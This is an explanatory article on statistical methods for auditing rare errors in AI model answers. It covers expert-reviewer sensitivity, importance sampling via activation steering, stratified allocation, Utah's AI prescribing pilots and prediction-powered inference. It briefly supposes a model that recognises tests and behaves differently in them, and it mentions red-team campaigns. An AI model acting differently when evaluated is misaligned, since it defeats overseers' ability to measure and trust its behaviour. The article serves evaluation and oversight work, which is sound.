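Reviewing more answers can compensate for the errors a reviewer misses, though it takes more work, as long as the reviewer can detect some of them. If the reviewer can detect none, a larger sample does not help, and only a reviewer who can see the errors will change the result.

Replacing a reviewer who catches 20% of errors with a perfect one helps at most as much as reviewing five times as many answers. Kaur also counts stricter scoring rules, such as one that flags borderline answers, as more sensitive. A stricter rule can raise the observed rate by much more than a factor of five, but the evaluation then measures borderline answers. The developer would still have to show that a model with fewer borderline answers also makes fewer real errors.

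A search that separates good models from bad ones can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable are multiplied by nine. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the odds are multiplied by only 1.5. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because the attackers choose each prompt based on the last answer. Estimating the 90% figure requires running the same campaign on a model known to have the fault.

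### Testing the independence assumption

Kaur's results depend on trials being roughly independent. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten with ρ at 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 274 and the ratio would move from 0.77 to 0.87, even closer to no evidence. Kaur acknowledges this kind of clustering, but for errors that only specialists can detect, the reviewer can create a more serious dependence between trials.

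Suppose there is a 20% chance that the only reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise these errors, and that the reviewer otherwise catches every one. A reviewer without that knowledge never finds any, so the chance of a clean result is at least 20% whatever the error rate. A 95% upper limit on the error rate would require that chance to fall to 5%, so a clean result can't provide one at any sample size.

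The likelihood ratio moves away from 1 and then returns to it. Again starting from even odds between 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean answers lower the chance of the higher rate to 45%. It falls to its lowest point, about 38%, after roughly 2,400 clean answers, then rises to 44% after 5,000 and 50% after 50,000. At either rate, a competent reviewer would almost certainly have found an error in 50,000 answers, so by then the best explanation for a clean result is that the reviewer can't see the errors. Having the same person read more answers can't settle whether this is true, but using seeded errors or a second reviewer with different training can.

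The prompts may also not represent real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 in similarity to each other, but only 0.057 to the real queries. Finding no errors on one set of prompts doesn't limit how many there could be on the other, unless there is reason to expect similar error rates. Auditors can avoid this by randomly sampling real conversations, where privacy rules allow it. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them would be a harder problem, because all the test answers would then share a single cause.

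### Sampling likely failures more heavily

At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer would need to read about 300,000 ordinary answers to come across 30 errors. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by drawing answers from an altered version of the model that makes errors more often, then giving each error a weight to undo the alteration:

**weight = probability of the answer under the real model / probability under the altered model**

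Suppose the real model gives a particular wrong answer 0.01% of the time and the altered model gives it 10% of the time. In 500 answers from the altered model, a reviewer finds that error about 50 times, each with a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 recovers the true rate of 0.01%.

Angell and colleagues made the altered models by adding a vector to a model's internal activations, which pushed it towards harmful answers. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, though only in two small models and on 20 leading questions for each trait.

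Evaluators can also use importance sampling to choose questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which benchmark problems a model is likely to get wrong and samples those more often, with the aim of measuring failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

The method assumes that the altered model can make every error the real one makes. Even a tiny probability is enough in principle, but in practice the error has to appear in the sample. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, on programming tasks where tests could detect insecure code. On one task, the altered model's failures included none of the insecure programs that direct sampling had found, and the reweighted estimate was about 1% of the true rate. On another such task, the estimate was 11 times the true rate. An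 altered medical model might likewise invent drugs in half its answers but never make the subtle dosing error that worries a paediatrician.

### Extrapolating from failures that do occur

Reichherzer and colleagues' preferred method relies on a different assumption. They compare a model before and after safety training to measure how the training changed the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word). Reversing that change, and then going further, makes failures common. From one batch of 1,024 answers, they calculate the failure rate and how fast its logarithm is changing, then extend a straight line with that slope back to the real model.

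The main example used a small model trained to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand ordinary answers typically contained no failures, but a batch of 1,024 altered answers contained 124. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimated failure rate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line back to the real model, where failures are too rare to check this assumption without a great deal of sampling.

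*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates across questions instead. It estimates each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It then uses the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of questions.

The method assumes that each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the logarithm of the worst question's probability shrinks by a constant factor. If the worst question in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the worst question in 10,000, and doing so again gives about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

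Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for deciding where to look but too imprecise for comparing two similar models. A fit to ten points depends a lot on which questions are in the sample. The forecasts also assume that future questions will come from the same distribution as the test questions, but users' questions may come from a different one.

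### The grader still has to see the error

All of these methods need a human or automated grader to decide which answers are wrong. If the grader passes every specialist-only error, each one adds zero to the importance sampling sum, and their estimated rate is zero. In Jones and colleagues' method, a question that produces only such errors gets an elicitation probability of zero and never enters the top ten. The forecast may therefore be accurate for errors the grader can detect but leave out those that only specialists can.

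The published tests mostly avoid this difficulty. Reichherzer and colleagues detected insecure code automatically, and Jones and colleagues mostly looked for fixed phrases or keywords, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. Angell and colleagues used AI judges and list the judges' mistakes as a limitation. The methods are still largely untested on answers that only a specialist can grade.

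Sampling from a model altered to make errors more often could greatly reduce specialist grading time, provided that the developer has access to the model's probabilities and the altered model makes the right kinds of error. At four minutes each, 500 answers from an altered model would take a specialist about 33 hours, compared with 20,000 hours for 300,000 ordinary ones. The specialist might also catch a larger share of errors in the altered batch, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common, so the auditor would have to measure sensitivity on that batch rather than reuse a figure from ordinary reviewing.

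## Dividing expert audits among subject areas

Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 are about drugs for rare diseases, and 15% of those 1,000 are wrong. A random sample of 300 answers will include three about these drugs on average, and about one such sample in twenty will include none. The sample has a 64% chance of containing no wrong answers about these drugs, so even a perfect reviewer would probably find no errors in this area.

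An auditor can avoid this by sorting the answers into strata and choosing how many to check in each.

### Forming the strata

Subfield is the obvious first way to divide an audit, because both the model's error rate and the reviewers' knowledge vary with it. Answers can also be divided by stakes, since a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date in a drug's history. Dividing by novelty helps too, because a model's training data usually contains thousands of discussions of a common question and few or none of an unusual one. The same kind of specialist should be able to judge every answer in a stratum. If half the answers need a pharmacist and half need a geneticist, no single figure for reviewer sensitivity (the share of errors reviewers catch) describes the stratum.

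Using every division at once produces too many strata. Twenty subfields, three levels of stakes and two of novelty make 120 strata, so a few hundred expert checks would allow only two or three in each. It is more practical to group answers first by who can judge them, then split a stratum further only where stakes or likely error rates clearly differ.

Someone also has to sort all the answers before the review begins, probably with an AI classifier. If the classifier files 100 of the 1,000 rare-disease answers under general questions, a sample of 5,000 general answers will include five or six of them, which a generalist will read. One inexpensive precaution is to search the general answers for drug names and show a specialist some of the results.

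### Splitting a fixed budget

The simplest rule, *proportional allocation*, is to check the same fraction of every stratum. Each stratum then appears in the sample in its true proportion, but a small stratum gets few checks.

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule that gives more checks to strata where the outcome varies more. The version that allows for cost is

**n_h is proportional to N_h·S_h/√c_h**

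Stratum h contains N_h answers, of which n_h are to be checked at a cost of c_h each. S_h is the standard deviation of the outcome within the stratum and is unrelated to the sensitivity s. When each answer is either right or wrong and a share p_h are wrong, S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)).

The rule comes from comparing what an extra dollar buys in each stratum. Uncertainty about stratum h adds N_h²·S_h²/n_h to the variance of the estimated total number of errors. One more check lowers that by about N_h²·S_h²/n_h² and costs c_h. If a dollar lowers the variance more in one stratum than in another, the auditor should move money there, and should stop when N_h²·S_h²/(n_h²·c_h) is equal everywhere. Solving for n_h gives the rule. For a total budget C, the actual numbers are

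**n_h = C × (N_h·S_h/√c_h) / (sum of N_k·S_k·√c_k over all strata k)**

The table applies both rules to an invented example with a budget of $50,000. The last column adds severity weights of 1, 5 and 50.

| Stratum | Answers | Error rate | Cost of a check | Checks, proportional | Checks, Neyman | Checks, Neyman with severity weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90,000 | 1% | $5 | 3,947 | 5,261 | 652 |
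| Medical | 9,000 | 4% | $60 | 395 | 299 | 185 |
| Rare-disease drugs | 1,000 | 15% | $150 | 44 | 38 | 237 |

Without severity weights, the Neyman rule gives the rare-disease stratum even fewer checks than proportional allocation does, because the stratum's standard deviation is 3.6 times that of the general stratum but the square root of its cost per check is 5.5 times as large. With 38 checks, an auditor who found the expected number of errors could say only that the stratum's error rate was between about 4% and 26%.

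The Neyman rule is designed to estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, but even by that measure it hardly improves on proportional allocation. In the example, the overall rate is 1.41%, with a standard error of 0.170 percentage points under the Neyman rule and 0.176 under proportional allocation.

Stratifying can help much more when the strata separate right answers from wrong ones well. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, estimated the accuracy of an image classifier from small labelled samples. They sorted the images into ten strata by the predicted chance that the classifier was right, based on its own confidence or a stronger model's. On some tasks this made the estimate about ten times as efficient as simple random sampling, and on others it made no difference. They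 recommend always stratifying, with proportional allocation as the default.

When strata get different sampling fractions, the auditor must weight the results back to their true sizes:

**overall error rate = sum of (N_h/N) × (error rate found in stratum h)**

The raw error rate across all the checks can be badly wrong. In the last column of the table, specialists would find about 49 errors in 1,074 checks, or 4.6%, more than three times the true rate.

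### Severity weights

A severity weight of 50 means that the auditor treats one error about a rare-disease drug as equal to 50 errors in general answers. The aim is then to estimate the total weighted harm, and the allocation rule becomes

**n_h is proportional to w_h·N_h·S_h/√c_h**

where w_h is the weight. In the example, the rare-disease stratum contains 11% of the errors but 74% of the weighted harm. The weights raise its share of the budget from 11% to 71%, and the 237 checks narrow the range for its error rate to roughly 11% to 19%. The price is a worse estimate of the plain overall rate, whose standard error more than doubles to 0.37 points.

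The allocation depends on the harm weights, which statistics can't supply. If the rare-disease weight were 10 instead of 50, the stratum would get 110 checks instead of 237. Specialists are the best judges of what happens to a patient who follows a wrong dose. But they have no special authority on whether that harm is as bad as 10 or 50 wrong answers about, say, a tax deadline, because that isn't a medical question. The developer pays for the checks, so it has a reason to prefer low weights in expensive strata.

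Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has run a state-approved pilot in Utah in which an AI renews prescriptions. About three months later, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the company had analysed the cases where its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed. The company graded the cases on a published scale of medical risk, and those it reported ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". A published scale makes the grading easier to check, but the company being audited still supplied the analysis.

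In an April letter, the state's medical licensing board urged the AI office to suspend the pilot. The board argued that it was in the best position to assess the program (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

An auditor can make such disputes less damaging by fixing the weights before seeing any results and publishing the unweighted error rate for each stratum, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can apply others. This won't fully make up for badly chosen weights, because a stratum with a low weight will have had few checks and its error rate will be uncertain.

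A single weight also treats all errors in a stratum as equally serious. An answer about a rare disease might misspell a drug manufacturer's name or give ten times the safe dose. If questions about manufacturers and questions about doses are easy to tell apart, they belong in different strata.

### Finding at least one error

Sometimes an auditor only needs to find one error, not estimate the error rate. If one dangerous dose would be enough to withdraw a feature, the sample should be large enough that reviewers will probably see at least one if there are enough of them to matter. Nuclear inspectors do the same when they check a store of sealed items. They work out how many items someone would have to empty or replace to divert a significant amount of nuclear material, and then how many they must check to have a good chance of finding one that has been tampered with. Financial auditors use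 similar calculations to look for false entries. Both call this *attribute sampling*, because each item either has the fault or doesn't.

Take a stratum of N answers that contains d errors. If the reviewer reads n of them, chosen at random, any particular error has a chance of n/N of being in the sample and a chance s of being caught if it is. The reviewer therefore misses it with probability 1 − n·s/N. The chance β of missing all d errors is about

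**β = (1 − n·s/N)^d**

and solving for n gives

**n ≈ (N/s)(1 − β^(1/d))**

With N = 1,000, d = 10 and β = 5%, a perfect reviewer must read about 259 answers, and a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.5 must read 518. At a sensitivity of 0.21, the average for first-pass reviewers in Cecil and Freedman's medical study, the formula gives 1,233 answers, more than the stratum contains. That reviewer could read the entire stratum and still have a 9% chance of catching none of the ten errors. Two such reviewers who missed errors independently could reach the target by both reading the same 689 answers.

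The auditor must choose d, the smallest number of errors that the audit must not overlook. This choice strongly affects how many answers must be read. If d is 1, a perfect reviewer must read 950 of 1,000 answers to have a 95% chance of catching a single error among them.

Large strata need only slightly more checks than small ones if the tolerable error rate is the same. At 1%, a perfect reviewer must read 259 of the 1,000 rare-disease answers, 295 of the 9,000 medical ones and 299 of the 90,000 general ones. For very large strata, the formula gives the same answer as the zero-event bound. The rare-disease checks would cost $38,850, and all three strata together about $58,000, which is over budget. The Neyman rule allots 38 checks to the rare-disease answers, which would have only a 32% chance of finding at least one error if ten answers were wrong.

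An auditor who wants both an overall error rate and a good chance of catching dangerous errors therefore has to decide which goal takes priority. One sensible approach is to set aside enough money for attribute sampling in the few strata where a single error could do serious harm, then divide the rest by the Neyman rule or in proportion to stratum size.

### When the pilot can't see the errors

The Neyman rule requires an estimate of each stratum's error rate before the audit has measured it. Auditors usually get these estimates from a small pilot review, which is cheapest to run with generalists. But generalists will underestimate the error rate in strata where most errors are ones only specialists can detect.

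In the invented example, suppose generalists in a pilot estimate the error rate at 1% for general answers, 1% for medical ones and 0.5% for those on rare-disease drugs. The rule then assigns 7,197 checks to general answers, 208 to medical ones and 10 to rare-disease drugs. The standard error of the overall rate rises to 0.197 points, so proportional allocation would have been more precise. A specialist who reads only ten rare-disease answers also has a 20% chance of finding no error, which would appear to confirm the pilot. If the pilot covered 100 answers on these drugs, the generalists most likely flagged none, in which case p_h and S_h are zero and the rule assigns the stratum no checks.

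Fogliato and colleagues found the same failure with images. On one dataset, the Neyman rule gave too little of the budget to the images the classifier was most sure about, although its accuracy on them varied considerably. On some tasks the rule produced worse estimates than simple random sampling. It became reliable only when they used the stronger model's predictions, corrected against known labels, which a new audit might not have.

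Replacing the generalists with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes a software library for auditing AI systems that can apply the Neyman rule by spending more in strata where the AI judge's verdicts vary more. If the judge passes every rare-disease answer, its verdicts there don't vary, so the rule would direct little spending to that stratum even if the judge missed errors in it.

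An auditor who knows the reviewers' sensitivity, s, can still divide checks wrongly by using the share of answers flagged to calculate S_h. When errors are rare, that share is p·s, where p is the true error rate, so S_h comes out at about √(p·s). But the auditor later has to divide the flagged share by s to estimate the true rate, which also magnifies the sampling error, so the rule should use about √(p/s) instead. For a true error rate of 4% and a sensitivity of 0.25, the flagged share gives an S_h of 0.1, but the correct value is 0.4. With perfect reviewers, it would be 0.2. A stratum with poor reviewers therefore needs more checks than an otherwise similar one with good reviewers, even though fewer of its answers are flagged.

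*A minimum for every stratum* is the simplest protection. Merad and colleagues advise at least about 50 expert labels per stratum for standard confidence intervals, and resampling methods for smaller samples. In the example, raising the rare-disease stratum from 38 checks to 50 would mean about 208 fewer general checks and 12 fewer medical ones, but would barely change the standard error of the overall rate. Even if a perfect reviewer found no errors in those 50 checks, the stratum's error rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. Minimums also become expensive with many strata. At $150 a check, 50 checks in each of 200 subfields would cost $1.5 million.

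Specialists can run the pilot instead. Thirty answers from each stratum would cost $6,450, or 13% of the budget. A pilot that small gives only a rough error rate, but that is good enough because the rule depends on the rate's square root. If specialists found 7.5% instead of the true 15%, S_h would be too low by only about a quarter. The auditor should still allow for a pilot that finds no errors, commonly by adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer, so that 0 in 30 counts as 1 in 32, or about 3%.

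Using the pilot's answers both to decide how many more to check and to calculate the final estimate can bias the result. Suppose a specialist reads ten answers from a stratum with a true error rate of 15%. If none is wrong, the auditor stops there and records 0%. Otherwise the specialist reads another 90, and the auditor records the error rate over all 100. The average recorded rate is then 12.3%, because the further answers dilute an unusually high error rate in the pilot, but no further answers are checked when the pilot finds no errors by chance.

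Two simple methods avoid this problem. The auditor can base the estimate on the second sample alone, or combine the two stages with weights fixed before the pilot, such as 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Both methods require a second sample from every stratum, though it can be smaller where the pilot was clean.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's two prescribing pilots divide review by time instead of by subject. Physicians check everything at first and gradually check less. Doctronic's pilot covers renewals of existing prescriptions. Nolla Health's, which began in October 2026, covers new prescriptions for topical acne treatments.

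| | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews every case before the AI issues it | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | About the next 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physician reviews a sample | Weekly | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |

The Nolla figures come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and the Doctronic ones from the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

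Reviewing every early case is a good way to catch common faults before they reach many patients, but it reveals much less about rare ones. If physicians never missed an error and found none in Nolla's 500 second-stage cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be 0.6%. In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical professionals working mostly from memory caught 12% of errors. If the physicians reviewing Nolla's cases also caught only 12%, the limit would be 5%, though acne prescriptions are probably easier to check than long medical answers.

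Reports differ about where the second stage ends. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser as expecting it to cover roughly the next 500 patients. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, says it covers the first 500 prescriptions. If that total includes the first 100, the second stage has only 400 cases and the limit for a perfect reviewer is 0.75%. Several prescriptions for one patient would also provide less evidence than the same number for different patients.

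Finding no errors in the next 500 recommendations would be surprising. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. If they disagreed with close to 4%, they should disagree with about 20 of the next 500. A report of no errors would then mean that nobody counted those disagreements as errors, or that physicians were approving prescriptions they would not have written themselves. Auditors need to define an error before they start, and record which disagreements fall outside that definition.

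Nolla's program is close to a single stratum, because it accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne and the AI can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance. But a pooled result can hide errors in a small group of patients. For example, doctors usually avoid some of these creams in pregnancy. If 25 of the 500 patients were pregnant, finding no errors would only put an upper limit of about 12% on the error rate among them. The reviewers need only be licensed physicians, so an error that only a dermatologist would notice could pass through all three stages.

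The case for strata is much stronger in Doctronic's pilot. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that they include psychiatric medicines and birth control. The agreement counts patients across the whole program. If each patient renewed one drug, a drug that accounts for one renewal in 500 would have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 250 patients and an 8% chance of not appearing among the first 1,250. After that, a review of 5–10% of all renewals would include it only occasionally.

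JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a stricter rule, in which physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI may approve others in that class. That would set a minimum sample per stratum. If the reviewers missed nothing and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% in every class, whereas 250 patients in total would give that bound only for the average across classes. The stricter rule would also take far longer, since ten classes would need 2,500 reviews and the pilot had not finished its first 250 patients after about three months. The text of the agreement supports a single count of 250 patients across all classes.

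In the proposal attached to the agreement, Doctronic cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time and "no clinical hallucinations occurred". Finding none in 500 consultations puts the same 0.6% upper limit on the hallucination rate as 500 clean cases at Nolla would put on the error rate there. The consultations were also a different task from renewing prescriptions.

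The final stage has to detect change, for example after a model update, and how well it does so depends on the sample size. If physicians read 20 prescriptions a week and a new fault made 2% of prescriptions wrong, they would have a 33% chance of seeing a faulty one in any given week. They would take three weeks on average to find the first, and longer if they overlooked some.

Checking every week also creates false alarms. If the auditor tests each weekly sample separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 40 weeks is 87%. Merad and colleagues' library includes confidence limits that keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level however often the auditor looks. These limits are wider than ordinary ones, so real faults take somewhat longer to confirm.

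The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which it signed with Nolla, allows the company to share de-identified patient data with state-approved third-party auditors. An auditor could send dermatologists a few dozen cases from each higher-risk group without waiting for those cases to appear in the weekly sample.

### OpenAI's review of mental-health conversations

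In October 2025, OpenAI reported a review that spent nearly all of its expert time on very rare conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses in difficult conversations about mental health. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01% of messages, signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05%, and signs of unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT in 0.03%. A random sample of 1,800 messages would have had an 84% chance of including no signs of psychosis or mania.

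The clinicians compared a new version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o and found fewer undesirable responses in all three groups.

| Type of conversation | Responses reviewed | Fall in undesirable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other serious symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% |

The groups are similar in size, although some kinds of conversation are up to five times as common as others. This is far from proportional allocation, but it was the better choice here because OpenAI wanted to know whether the new model was better in each kind of conversation, and each comparison needs enough cases of its own. Even if a fifth of responses to people with signs of psychosis were harmful, they would add only 0.002 percentage points to the error rate over all messages, too little for anyone to notice.

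The published reductions don't show how often users receive a bad response. A 39% fall could be from 50% to about 30%, or from 5% to about 3%. OpenAI also deliberately chose difficult cases, so the error rate in the sample would be higher than in ordinary conversations of the same type. OpenAI would need a random sample from each group to estimate the rate for users.

It would also need to find the group reliably. Software has to pick out one message in 10,000 before a clinician can read it, and a person whose delusions sound like ordinary enthusiasm may never enter the stratum. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates of such rare events. Clinicians could check for missed cases by reading a sample of conversations that the software nearly flagged.

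The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the responses. Because they disagreed this often, the result for a group depends partly on which clinicians read it, so several clinicians should read at least some of the same responses in every group. With a fixed number of clinician hours, the auditor has to choose between having clinicians read more conversations and having more clinicians read each one.

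## Estimating error rates from cheap ratings and partial expert judgements

An auditor who can afford only a few hundred specialist readings can usually afford a cheap rating of every answer, from a crowd rater or an AI model. Cheap ratings are too unreliable to give an error rate on their own, but they can reduce the number of specialist readings needed for a given level of precision. The simplest way to combine the two is *two-phase sampling*, in which every answer gets a cheap rating and specialists then read only some of them.

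Suppose a cheap rater goes through 10,000 answers and flags 300. Specialists check every flag and confirm 240 errors. An auditor who stopped there would report an error rate of 2.4%. But the specialists also read a random 400 of the 9,700 unflagged answers and find 8 errors, or 2%. If the rest of the unflagged pile is like this sample, it contains about 194 errors:

**240 + 9,700 × 8/400 = 240 + 194 = 434**

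The error rate is therefore about 4.3%, and the cheap rater's sensitivity is 240/434, or about 55%.

With only eight errors to extrapolate from, the 95% interval for the error rate in the unflagged pile runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%, so the total could be anywhere from about 320 to 620. Each error in the sample represents 24 in the pile, so it is worth asking a second specialist to adjudicate all eight. Errors the specialists miss are harder to correct for. If they catch only 60% of the errors they read, the pile contains about 323 errors rather than 194. If they find none in the sample, the formula gives a total of 240 with no apparent uncertainty, even though the zero-event bound allows for another 73 errors in the pile.

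The 400 answers also have to go to specialists in the right subfields, because specialist-only errors are concentrated among the unflagged answers and generalists would also miss most of them. In Cecil and Freedman's medical study, checking a random sample of the sections nobody had flagged would have given an estimate of the errors every earlier reader had missed.

### The discard pile in legal review

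Lawyers have used this arithmetic for years. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents the other side has validly requested, and may have to search millions of files to find them. Software often sets most of the files aside before anyone reads them.

A search order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), from the federal district court for northern Illinois, sets out how a party using such software must check the result. A lawyer who knows the case judges 3,000 documents. Of these, 500 come from the pile that the review marked as relevant, 500 from the pile that human reviewers rejected, and 2,000 from the pile that nobody read. The lawyer doesn't know which pile a document came from or what earlier reviewers decided. Multiplying each pile's size by the share of relevant documents in its sample gives three totals, and

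**recall = relevant documents found / (found + wrongly rejected + never read)**

The order describes a recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review. The cheap rater in the example, at 55%, would fall below that range. The order also requires the parties to consider whether the missed documents are new and important or near-copies of what they already have. An AI auditor should consider the content of the eight missed errors too, since eight misspelt names and eight wrong doses give the same estimate.

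Legal reviewers call the share of relevant documents in the unread pile *elusion*, which Relativity's *Review validation statistics* describes as the "error rate of the discard pile". Low elusion can be misleading when the pile is large. In the example, elusion is only 2%, but the pile holds 45% of all the errors. In a worked example from ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, an elusion interval of 0.06% to 0.81% means that between 60 and 810 relevant documents remain in the pile, and recall is between 83% and 99%.

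ACEDS warns elsewhere that sampling only the discard pile can also overestimate recall, so the piles people have already reviewed need sampling too. An auditor who counted all 300 flags as errors without checking them would put the cheap rater's sensitivity at 300/494, or 61%.

According to *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024), recall estimates are valid only when they come from independent judgements, and validation in lawsuits seldom meets that condition. It helps if the lawyer doesn't know which pile each document came from, and the same precaution would help in an AI audit. Specialists who know that an answer comes from the unflagged pile may expect no errors and miss more as a result. Mixing the 300 flagged answers with the 400 unflagged ones makes the specialists judge both by the same standard.

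### An average plus a correction

*Prediction-powered inference*, a method that researchers introduced in 2023, starts from the cheap ratings and uses the experts to correct them. The auditor first averages the cheap ratings over all 10,000 answers. With 300 flags, that gives 3%. Specialists then read a random sample from the whole set, flagged and unflagged together. For each answer they read, the auditor subtracts the cheap rating from the specialist's verdict, which gives +1 for an error the cheap rater missed, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when the two agree. The average difference is the correction:

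**estimate = average cheap rating on all answers + average (expert verdict − cheap rating) on the expert sample**

If the specialists read 700 answers and find 14 missed errors and 4 false alarms, the correction is (14 − 4)/700, or 1.4 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 4.4%.

A cheap rater who flags too few errors lowers the first term and raises the second by the same amount on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the rater is. If the rater mostly agrees with the specialists, most differences between their verdicts are zero, and the average difference varies less from sample to sample than the error rate computed from the specialists' verdicts alone. This makes the estimate more precise.

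A later version adds a number λ that controls how much weight the cheap ratings get:

**estimate = average expert verdict + λ × (average cheap rating on all answers − average cheap rating on the expert sample)**

If the 700 answers happen to include 30 flagged ones instead of the expected 21, they probably include too many errors as well, and the second term lowers the estimate to compensate. Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 removes the cheap ratings from the estimate. The best value in the example is 0.78. With a well-chosen λ and a large sample, the method does at least as well as using the experts alone.

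The saving depends on the correlation between cheap ratings and expert verdicts. If the cheap ratings cover the whole set, tuning λ reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of that correlation. In the example the correlation is 0.65, so the variance falls by about 43%, and 700 specialist readings give the same precision as about 1,160 would without the cheap ratings.

Merad and colleagues measured how much an AI judge reduces the need for expert labels, using 568 conversations between users and AI systems that experts had already classified as risky or safe. The experts had rated 52.5% of the conversations risky, while the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated about 65.5% risky. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimates were as precise as estimates from 143 to 157 expert labels alone, and their intervals contained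 the true rate about as often as they should. The judge's ratings alone gave the narrowest interval, but it was centred on the wrong rate.

The judge's ratings don't reduce the number of specialist judgements needed when only specialists can detect the errors. If the judge passes every answer about rare-disease drugs, its estimated error rate there is zero, and the correction equals the error rate that the specialists found in their sample. The corrected estimate is still unbiased, but it is no more precise than one from the specialists' sample alone. It estimates the error rate specialists would report if they read every answer, so it can't account for errors they would miss.

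### A separate correction for each stratum

An AI judge might agree closely with the specialists on general answers but pass every answer about rare-disease drugs. A single λ would be a compromise between the two. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) calculates a separate correction and λ for each stratum, then weights the results by stratum size. The auditor can then rely heavily on the judge for general answers and hardly at all for answers about the drugs.

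Fisch and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the stratified version has no more variance than the unstratified one if each stratum gets its proportional share of the labels. Stratifying helps most when the cheap rater is too harsh in one stratum and too lenient in another, or much noisier in one than in another.

The tests on real data used ten strata based on the cheap rater's scores. On Seahorse, a set of machine-written summaries, people had judged whether the source document supported each summary. The stratified method needed about 300 human ratings to match the precision of 600 ratings without a cheap rater. Part of that gain came from taking more human ratings in strata where the cheap rater was less confident. The cheap rater was a model trained for this particular judgement, and few auditors will have such a model in a narrow subfield.

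### How much to spend on experts

The methods so far take the number of expert labels as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best share of answers to send to experts from the price of each kind of rating. For right-or-wrong verdicts, let d be the share of answers on which the cheap rater and the experts disagree, and let V be the variance of the experts' verdicts, p(1 − p). If experts see a random share of the answers, the best share is

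**√[(cheap cost / expert cost) × d / (V − d)]**

In the example, the cheap rater missed 194 errors and raised 60 false alarms, so d is 2.54%, and V is 4.15%. If a cheap rating costs 5 cents and a specialist reading costs $60, the best share of answers to send to specialists is about 3.6%. A budget of $42,000 would then pay for cheap ratings of about 18,900 answers and specialist readings of about 680 of them. The standard error would be 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.77 if the whole budget went on 700 specialist readings. Combining the two kinds of rating would achieve a standard error of 0.77 points for about $27,000.

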